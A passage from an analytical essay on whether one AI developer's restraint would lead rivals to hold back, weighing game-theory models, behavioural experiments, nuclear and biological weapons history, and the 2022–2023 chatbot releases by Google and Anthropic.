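In every row, someone finishes unless there is a catastrophe. One laboratory's restraint delays its rivals by only about two months but lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Of those, 14 points would remain even if the rivals ignored the restraint, because the laboratory itself would be doing less dangerous work. This depends on Gan's assumption that each laboratory adds its own share of the danger. In the earlier model of a shared catastrophe, a second builder added no danger, so stopping while a fixed rival continued would not have made anyone safer. The 75% is also an assumption, at the top of the range Gan considers.

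The number of laboratories can determine whether rivals respond to our slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. When we slow down, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if there are at least three laboratories, getting further ahead also raises its chance of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a surviving laboratory is worth without it, where *N* is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 15 for five, so a small slowdown is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more laboratories.

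A laboratory that left the race altogether could have a larger effect. Gan finds that with only two competitors, each spends 11% of its computing power on research and takes about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Part of the reason is that Gan assumes the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so each of the two causes a larger share of it and has more reason to be careful.

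Replaceability could reverse this result, because Gan's calculation does not transfer the departing laboratory's computing power to its rivals. If the two rivals split that computing power equally and still spent half of their larger totals on research, the same formulas imply that they would finish in just under 16 months, sooner than if all three had raced.

A developer that stays in the race may also influence how carefully its rivals work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competitors choose how much effort to put into safety. Each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but this encourages the others to do the same.

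In Gan's model, delay makes AI safer only because safety research continues while other work slows down, so developers know more when they reach each new level of capability. Without that learning, a slower pace would only prolong the time developers spend running dangerous systems, and racing laboratories wouldn't choose to slow down, nor would a common rule require it.

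## Laboratory experiments on how people answer restraint

In the models, a self-interested rival matches our restraint only under certain conditions, such as a stag hunt or repeated play. Real people often behave differently, returning a favour even when it costs them money or racing even when neither side gains. Economists and psychologists have measured this by paying volunteers to play the same games. In these experiments, "cooperating" corresponds to holding back, and "competing" or "defecting" to building.

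### When players know the other's move

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had 80 Princeton students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. The experimenters sometimes revealed the opponent's move before the student chose.

| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had competed | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
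| Nothing | 37% |

Many students competed when they knew the opponent's move, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if we would make the same choice whichever of two things were true, we should also make it without knowing which is true. The argument for building applies the same principle. The principle was sound advice for these students because they couldn't affect an opponent's move, but many didn't follow it. Shafir and Tversky think that people often fail to work through each possibility when they are uncertain, and they explain the appeal of taking one box in Newcomb's puzzle the same way.

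The results for students who knew their opponent's move matter more to a developer thinking of stopping in public. Students made the choice equivalent to building 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had built and 84% of the time when they knew the opponent had held back, a drop of 13 percentage points. Under the racing advocates' payoffs, restraint has to lower the rival's chance of building by more than 50 percentage points for holding back to score better than building. Against a rival who responds as these students did, a developer would score about 2.1 by building and about 0.5 by holding back.

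Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found more evidence of reciprocity. Their players, in Britain and the United States, moved one after the other. The first player's choice affected whether the second cooperated more than the payoffs, repetition, country or gender did. Clark and Sefton conclude that second players who cooperated were mostly reciprocating, since unconditional altruists would have cooperated whatever the first player did. But players reciprocated less when it cost them more, and cooperation declined as they repeated the game.

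The contrast may arise because a first mover in a sequential game knows the other player will see the choice, so cooperating openly shows trust. The Princeton students instead learned of their opponents' moves from the experimenters. If that is the explanation, a rival should respond better to a public pause than to one it discovers through spies.

### Players who copy and players who don't

A weak average response could come from many people who respond a little or from a few who closely match what others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, distinguished these cases by asking each player how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the others.

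The experiment was a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two people. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. Each person therefore earned the most by keeping everything, whatever the others did, although all four did better if everyone gave than if no one did. The 44 participants stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, and these answers could determine how much they actually contributed.

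Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. A third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, so cooperation could gradually decline even in a group made up entirely of them.

Suppose we drew a rival at random from this group, and that conditional cooperators would copy our choice while free riders would build regardless. The remaining sixth of the group follows some other pattern. If they would never build, building scores 2.33 and holding back scores 2. If they would copy us too, both choices score 2. But if we think a race is more dangerous and value it at 1 instead of 2, holding back still scores 2 and building scores at most 1.5. People who agree about how many rivals are conditional cooperators could therefore draw opposite conclusions from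 the experiment if they disagree about how dangerous a race is.

### Repeated play and mistakes

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain restraint if they care enough about later rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas to see whether people do so. Cooperation is more common when it can be an equilibrium, but many players still defect then. It reaches high levels only when cooperating is a good choice even for a player who is quite unsure what the other will do.

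Experience can also reduce cooperation. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, when the payoffs couldn't support cooperation as an equilibrium, cooperation fell to a low level as players played more games. If the payoffs reward building, a rival's first response to a pause may therefore be more cooperative than its later ones.

Letting one player move first can greatly increase cooperation. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, compared repeated games in which players chose at the same time with ones in which they took turns. Both had the same payoffs and the same conditions under which cooperation could be an equilibrium. When the incentive to cooperate was moderate, taking turns raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points. It made little difference when the incentive was very weak, because nearly everyone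 defected anyway, or very strong, because nearly everyone cooperated anyway. The second player in each round no longer had to guess what the first would do, so this is good evidence that uncertainty alone prevents some people from cooperating.

Governments also have to allow for accidents and misleading evidence. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied a version of the game in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's chosen move, one time in eight in the main treatments. Players saw the other's final move but not the one originally chosen. They received $10 for turning up and earned more according to their results.

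When the payoffs could support cooperation, successful players were often "lenient", meaning they didn't retaliate after a single defection. Many also forgave, returning to cooperation after a conflict. A separate team replicated the result in 2016, according to FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

A state that treats one suspicious data centre as proof of a secret AGI project would give up the advantage that lenient players had in the experiments. But those players could safely wait, because a defection cost them only a small part of their earnings and the next round began on equal terms. A government that thinks one win could end the contest has much less room to be lenient.

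### When one person can spoil it for everyone

Larger groups can fail to coordinate even when nobody wants to exploit anyone else. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put students in groups of 14 to 16 and asked each to choose a number from 1 to 7. A student's pay depended on that number and on the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

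This is a stag hunt for many players. No student could earn more by choosing a lower number than the rest of the group. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the only thing the players didn't know was what the others would choose. Yet after ten rounds the lowest number chosen in every group was 1, and about 70% of students were choosing it.

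But when the same two students played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7. Two AI developers that both prefer restraint may therefore reach it without an agreement, while fifteen with the same preferences probably can't. The experiment resembles AI development most closely if the most careless developer alone determines the danger to everyone. In Gan's model, each laboratory instead adds its own share of the danger.

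### An AI race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 340 people online and paired them to play a game about technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw what the other had chosen. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

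The company in front at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2. Participants also received £2 for taking part, and could earn up to £5 more from the whole session. But a winner that had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

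The table shows the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, calculated with the paper's formulas. It also shows the share of players' choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only we are Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Only we are Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
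| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

With a 10% maximum, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With 60% or 90%, the game is a stag hunt. A player facing a Safe rival loses money by choosing Unsafe, and two Unsafe players do far worse than two Safe ones. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. When Fernández Domingos and Han modelled four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at 90% was for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, which would have produced no Unsafe choices.

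In this experiment, raising the risk from 10% to 60% reduced Unsafe choices by only eight percentage points. Raising it from 60% to 90% made no difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted beforehand that it would. The eight-point drop is uncertain because they added the 10% version later and it had a much higher proportion of South African participants. These results matter because people who want to stop the AI race often hope that a clearer view of the danger will be enough.

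Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high as after a rival's Safe move. Given how often people chose Unsafe overall, that corresponds to roughly 67% after an Unsafe move and 46% after a Safe one. Against a rival who responds this way, building scores about 2.7 and holding back about 1.6 under the racing advocates' payoffs. Restraint would be the better choice only if it pushed the rival's chance of building below 11%.

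The true response may be smaller than 21 points. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn that the figures don't isolate the effect of one player's move on the next. Their supplementary analysis also allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. In that analysis, the estimated effect of a rival's Unsafe move on a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe is less than half as large and could be due to chance.

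The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development also needs qualifying. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe only when both players in the pair had just chosen Safe, and only in the version of the analysis that accounts for players' first moves. In the same analysis, players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. The first result still matters for a leader considering a pause, because a company that trails after mutual restraint has a motive to catch up that a company in an equal position lacks.

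### How advisers respond to a Chinese programme

Experts may react differently from online volunteers. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise an American president during an imaginary crisis, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

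Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

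Advisers who saw the same reports recommended opposite policies, which is some evidence that the United States would not automatically race if China did. China was racing in every run, so the runs provide no evidence about how advisers would respond to Chinese restraint. To measure that, RAND would need to give similar groups a scenario in which China had paused and compare the recommendations.

### From players to companies and governments

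These games differ from an AI race most obviously in the size of the stakes. A player who reciprocated in the online race gave up a chance at £2, whereas a government that matched our restraint might think it was giving up lasting military superiority. Since Clark and Sefton found that people reciprocate less when it costs more, a rival that expects an enormous prize is probably less likely to copy us than a student in an experiment is. The catastrophe would also be far worse, which should encourage restraint, but players in the online race responded only weakly to greater danger.

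That danger also fell only on a winner that had been unsafe, so a player could avoid it completely by staying Safe. The experiment therefore gave people a reason for restraint that a shared catastrophe would not.

Players also had much better information than a government would have. They saw every move immediately and knew the rules and payoffs. Real pauses are harder to observe, so the experiments probably overstate how closely rivals would follow each other.

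Nearly all the players decided alone, but companies and governments decide as groups. Psychologists have repeatedly found that in a prisoner's dilemma, groups cooperate less with each other than individuals do, which they call the discontinuity effect. Members of a group tend to expect the other group to be hostile, and they support one another in putting their own side first. This makes a rival more likely to build after we hold back. The chance that a rival builds after we build can't rise much, because it was already 97% among the Princeton students, so the gap between the two chances probably narrows.

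Anonymity, by contrast, made it harder for the players to trust each other. Most could not talk to each other, so they could not make promises, and many would never meet again, so they had no reputation to protect. Companies and governments can build trust by negotiating over years and letting inspectors in. But they also bring old grievances to the negotiations, which strangers in a laboratory don't have.

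## What weapons history shows about building and restraint

Governments have often had to decide whether to build or give up a weapon while a rival faced the same choice, and the stakes were far higher than the £2 prize in the online race. For some of these decisions, archives and memoirs also show what each side believed about the other.

### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

The United States and Britain began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. In November 1944, an American intelligence team in newly captured Strasbourg found a leading German physicist's papers, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. It tested a bomb in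 July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project acted as if they accepted step 3 of the argument, that building is better even if the rival holds back. They had come to want the bomb for other reasons. Holloway thinks President Harry Truman used it mainly to force Japan to surrender, and also expected it to help him deal with Stalin.

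The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to know whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. An AI developer may sincerely say that it builds only because its rivals do, and still find new reasons to continue once they stop.

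The bomb also gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to build its own. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet wartime programme had only about twenty physicists. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Mateusz cites this as one of the clearest cases of a rival responding to an American project. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern argues that the American project's leaders should have asked what they would do after winning, since their success was bound to make other countries want the bomb.

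The dates support the claim that American success sped up the Soviet programme, but they don't show that Stalin would not have built a bomb if the Americans had stopped in 1944. Soviet scientists had started work on one in February 1943, after their government learned of the American and German efforts.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion. In 1949 American scientists expected such a bomb to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as existing weapons, but nobody knew how to make one. After the first Soviet atomic test that August, a group of scientists and officials urged the government to start a crash programme to develop it.

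The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but they feared the bomb could become a weapon of genocide.

Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They hoped the example would help to limit war, but they didn't assume the Soviet Union would follow it. They answered the objection that it might build the bomb anyway by saying that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that the United States could retaliate against a hydrogen bomb attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They disputed step 2 of the argument, because they didn't think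 holding back alone would be a disaster.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, favoured a conditional commitment. They wanted the United States to invite all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought it could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued the opposite to Truman. They said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

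Truman had asked whether the Soviet Union was able to build the bomb. To know whether its actions depended on his, he also needed to know whether it would still build the bomb if the United States held back. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had put that question to Oppenheimer and another committee member, James Conant, and couldn't understand why they hoped the Soviets would hold back in return. Bundy writes that neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

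### What the Soviet records show

Soviet records made public in the 1990s show that the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision and was watching the Americans closely. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), by the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, traces the official programme to a meeting in London in March 1948, when the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed American design. Soviet leaders took the design as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance, and in June they ordered research on a bomb of their own. But the American work had never been a very high priority. Like the Americans during the war, the Soviet leaders were responding to a threat they had overestimated.

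Soviet scientists drew up recommendations for the next stage in June 1949. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the programme, then made no new administrative decisions about it for nearly eight months, until the day of Truman's announcement. *The Race Accelerates*, a companion article by Goncharov, reports that the committee in charge discussed the bomb within four days of the announcement. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered work on two designs, with a first test due in 1952 and a full-scale device by 1954.

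The timing is good evidence that the announcement sped up the Soviet programme. It is weaker evidence that American silence would have stopped it, because the research was already official policy and the weapons centre had ordered the recruitment of more theorists in December. The records show much more about how the Soviet Union responded to American building than about how it would have responded to American restraint.

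American tests may have affected the date of the Soviet bomb more than Truman's announcement did. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952. A month later Beria told the Soviet scientists to "marshal every effort", but in 1953 the government backed a design that proved to be a dead end. A second large American explosion, in March 1954, convinced the scientists that an effective design existed and that it had to work in two stages. They discovered the crucial principle within weeks and tested their own true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. They had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952, so they would probably have found one eventually without the American test.

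### Whether the United States could have waited

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been right. He assumed the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and asked what would have happened if the United States had improved its atomic bombs and waited. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that was partly thermonuclear. York thought this test would have prompted an American crash programme with more public support, better computers and more experimental data than the one Truman started in 1950.

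| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the United States would have been at most a few months behind. York thought such a gap would hardly have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes much longer and the United States had more production capacity. In the most probable case, the United States would have kept a substantial lead, since York expected the Soviet bomb to come later if Soviet scientists had no American explosion to learn from. Goncharov's account supports this, although it gives more weight to the 1954 test than to the 1952 test York had in mind.

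York also thought delay might have left the decision to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance that they would have stopped the superbomb at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk.

Bundy found York's argument convincing technically but not politically. He thought any president would have been severely damaged politically if the Soviet Union had seemed to pull ahead after the United States chose to stay out. York's case also depends on the American stock of atomic bombs, which would have protected the country while it caught up. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI could quickly disarm all others will doubt that a country in second place would have similar protection.

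Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, thought that American restraint would have had no chance of spreading. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have tried to take advantage of it either way. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of the book by Susan Eisenhower and Roald Sagdeev (1990), notes that Sakharov felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's chief American advocate, than to Oppenheimer. Holloway is similarly doubtful in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*. According to a notice in Amok Dispatch, he cites Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

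Sakharov knew the programme from the inside but took no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed judgement about a choice Stalin never had to make. The restraint the committee recommended would also have been easy to mistake for a trick, because its members wanted to keep testing small fusion reactions to improve atomic bombs, and a suspicious government could have taken those tests for work on the superbomb. But even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, York could still be right about the risk, since he had assumed that the Soviet Union would continue its own work on the superbomb.

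### The offer nobody made

Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between the options he was given, but regretted that nobody had suggested a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have been a small step from the Fermi–Rabi proposal. The committee had pointed out that only a test could confirm that a design worked, so the ban would have kept both countries from having a proven weapon. Each could have continued theoretical research, and neither would have had to admit inspectors.

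Moscow tried to keep its first nuclear test secret in 1949, but the United States detected it. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, says Moscow wanted to avoid "giving the United States an incentive to accelerate" its nuclear work. So Soviet leaders expected the United States to respond to their progress. Holloway (1996) notes that the test might have stayed secret if the United States had not set up its detection system in time.

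We don't know whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban, because neither government raised the idea with the other. The Soviet Union had rejected American plans for international control of atomic energy, but those plans required intrusive inspections. Even a refusal would have been useful to Truman, because he had no direct evidence of how the Soviet Union would respond to restraint.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

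The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. In July 1961, while negotiators were still discussing a permanent ban, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that he had decided to resume testing. The tests began on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, and in October included the most powerful nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion.

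President John F. Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed banning tests everywhere except underground, which avoided a long dispute about inspections. The three governments signed a treaty on those terms in August.

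The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and considered it evidence that small unilateral steps can reduce tension. But a common cause, rather than one side responding to the other, might explain much of the sequence. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders in October 1962. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests, and neither had tested in the atmosphere since 1962. Neither leader was giving up something he urgently needed, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

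### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and that the country could rely on its nuclear arsenal instead. They also didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

At first the Soviet Union appeared to follow. It dropped its demand that any ban also cover chemical weapons, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing or keeping biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on these weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.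 In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The Soviet Union seems to have taken advantage of American restraint, but its motives are less clear. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s leading scientists persuaded the government that the country was falling behind in genetics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had made this worse by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

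Soviet leaders may have believed those reports and thought they were copying the United States, or they may simply have wanted the weapons, in which case they would probably have built them regardless. Nixon's restraint failed to stop them either way, but a government trying to avoid the same result would need a different remedy for each motive. Inspections of American laboratories might have reassured leaders who feared a secret programme, but would not have swayed leaders who wanted the weapons for their own sake.

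### The reciprocal cuts of 1991

President George H. W. Bush made a much larger offer on 27 September 1991. A month earlier, hardliners in Moscow had attempted a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials feared that the collapsing state would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to do the same.

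Gorbachev answered eight days later, matching most of Bush's list and adding a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

The collapse of the Soviet Union contributed to both leaders' decisions, since it gave each of them reason to worry about scattered warheads. But it doesn't explain why Gorbachev announced such similar cuts just over a week after Bush. Gorbachev's response is the best evidence among these cases that one side's restraint led the other to hold back.

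### Richardson's equations

Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, saw no such pattern in Soviet behaviour. "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build," he told Congress in 1979. In principle, statistics on military spending can be used to test whether a rival builds regardless of what the other side does.

The usual starting point is a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker whose *Arms and Insecurity* came out in 1960, after his death. Let *x* be our level of arms and *y* the rival's. They change at these rates:

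- ours: *ky* − *αx* + *g*
- the rival's: *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side builds up in response to the other's arms. The terms *α* and *β* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds each side back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead each side to arm even if the other had no weapons.

If *αβ* is greater than *kl*, cost outweighs reaction and each side settles at a steady level. Ours is (*βg* + *kh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*). If *kl* is greater, each build-up provokes a larger one and spending can grow without limit. Suppose the reaction terms *k* and *l* are both 0.5, the cost terms *α* and *β* are both 1, and the constants *g* and *h* are both 10. Each side then settles at 15/0.75, or 20.

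Now suppose we hold our arms at a lower level and the rival adjusts.

| Our level of arms | Level at which the rival settles |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 |

This rival responds to every cut, yet it keeps half its arms even if we give up all of ours, because *h* is still 10. People who disagree about whether a rival is responsive may be talking about different terms. Someone who says the rival would arm in any case is making a claim about *h*, while someone who says it would arm less if we cut is making a claim about *l*. Brown's remark implies that *l* is zero, but a rival with a positive *l* could also keep building while we cut if its *h* were rising.

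Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of two opposing alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, from 1909 to 1913. When he plotted each year's increase in their combined spending against the total, the points lay almost on a straight line, as the model predicts, but there were only four of them. He also added the two alliances' budgets together and assumed that both behaved alike, which made it impossible to tell how strongly either responded to the other. The combined total could have risen in the same way if each had expanded its forces for its own reasons.

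Later researchers tried to estimate the reaction terms separately, with mixed results. In studies of the United States and the Soviet Union, each country's budget often followed its own previous budget closely and the other's weakly or not at all. The economists Paul Dunne and Ron Smith and their colleagues found signs of mutual reaction between India and Pakistan but little between Greece and Turkey.

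The weak American and Soviet results favour Brown, but less than they seem to. Soviet budgets were secret, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of what Soviet defence cost in roubles. Errors of that size can hide a real reaction. Annual totals also miss responses that change what a country builds instead of how much it spends. Beria's committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's announcement, but this might hardly show in the Soviet defence budget for 1950. Statistics can also suggest a reaction where there was none, because a war or crisis that leads both countries to spend more will look like each responding to the other.

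### What separates the cases

Four differences might explain why rivals matched some acts of restraint and not others. In the table, visibility means how easily each side could see what the other was doing.

| Restraint | Visibility | Cost to the side that held back | Rival's own wish for the weapon or test | Verification | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958–61 | High for large tests | Moderate | Strong by 1961 | Each side's own detectors | Held back for nearly three years, then resumed |
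| Kennedy, 1963 | High | Low | Weak, after a long test series | Each side's own detectors | Held back |
| Nixon, 1969 | Low | Low | Strong | None | Signed a treaty and built in secret |
| Bush, 1991 | Partial | Low | Weak | None | Matched most of the cuts |

Of the possible explanations, how much the rival wanted the weapon fits these cases best. The Soviet Union held back in 1963 and 1991, when it had little use for what it gave up, and went ahead in 1961 and after 1969, when it saw something to gain. Verification fits less well, since Gorbachev made most of the 1991 cuts even though nobody inspected them.

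Visibility seems to have mattered more for what happened after a rival broke its word. The United States learned immediately of the Soviet tests in 1961 and was testing again within two weeks. But it took the United States nearly two decades to learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme. A government considering restraint therefore has to ask how long its rival could deceive it, as well as how likely the rival is to cheat.

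Countries did not give up very much in the cases where rivals matched their restraint. Kennedy could still test underground, and Bush gave up short-range weapons that had lost most of their purpose when Soviet forces began to leave Eastern Europe. Giving up little is also a weak signal of sincerity, which may be one reason why Alibek's colleagues didn't believe Nixon. An American decision to forgo the hydrogen bomb would have been a much harder test of whether a rival would match restraint. The Joint Chiefs thought it would put the country in intolerable danger, and Stalin clearly wanted the weapon. Judging by the other cases, he would probably not have copied a unilateral halt. Those cases are weaker evidence of how he would have answered a proposal for a mutual ban on tests, which the United States could have monitored from outside the Soviet Union.

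Four cases are too few to show which of four differences matters most, especially when several of them change together. It is also hard to judge how much a rival wanted a weapon except by what it went on to do, and using that judgment to explain what it did is circular. Some independent evidence exists, such as the test series the Soviet Union had completed by 1963, but a historian who knows how a case ended will easily find evidence that fits the outcome.

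The selection of cases may also mislead us. Historians write about famous arms races and treaties. If two governments each dropped an idea for a weapon because the other showed no interest in it, there may be little to write about. Restraint that a rival ignored may be just as obscure. We can't tell which kind of case is missing more often, so we don't know whether the well-known cases make rivals look more or less responsive than they are.

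Each case also shows only one row of the payoff table. The 1950 case shows what the Soviet Union did when the United States built, and the 1991 case shows what it did when the United States held back. To estimate how much American restraint changes a rival's conduct, we would need both responses from the same rival at the same time. Comparing 1950 with 1991 would mostly measure the difference between Stalin and Gorbachev.

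## What AI companies did when a rival moved

The history of weapons rarely shows how the same rival acted both when the other side built and when it held back. The chatbot business comes closer to showing this, because Google's managers faced both situations within two years.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced the chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the general public. Google's managers worried that the chatbot would state falsehoods and damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported within weeks that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in March. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's partner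 Microsoft, had hoped Google would react this way, and told The Verge in February that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

Google held back its chatbot while its main competitors held back theirs, then released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. This is good evidence that its release decisions depended on what others did. Its research decisions seem to have depended on them much less, because Google went on training larger language models while it kept them from the public. ChatGPT also showed that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot, and Google would probably have acted on that even if OpenAI had withdrawn the product a week later.

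Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it would have appeared around September 2022. On those dates, the delay put off the public race by about two and a half months.

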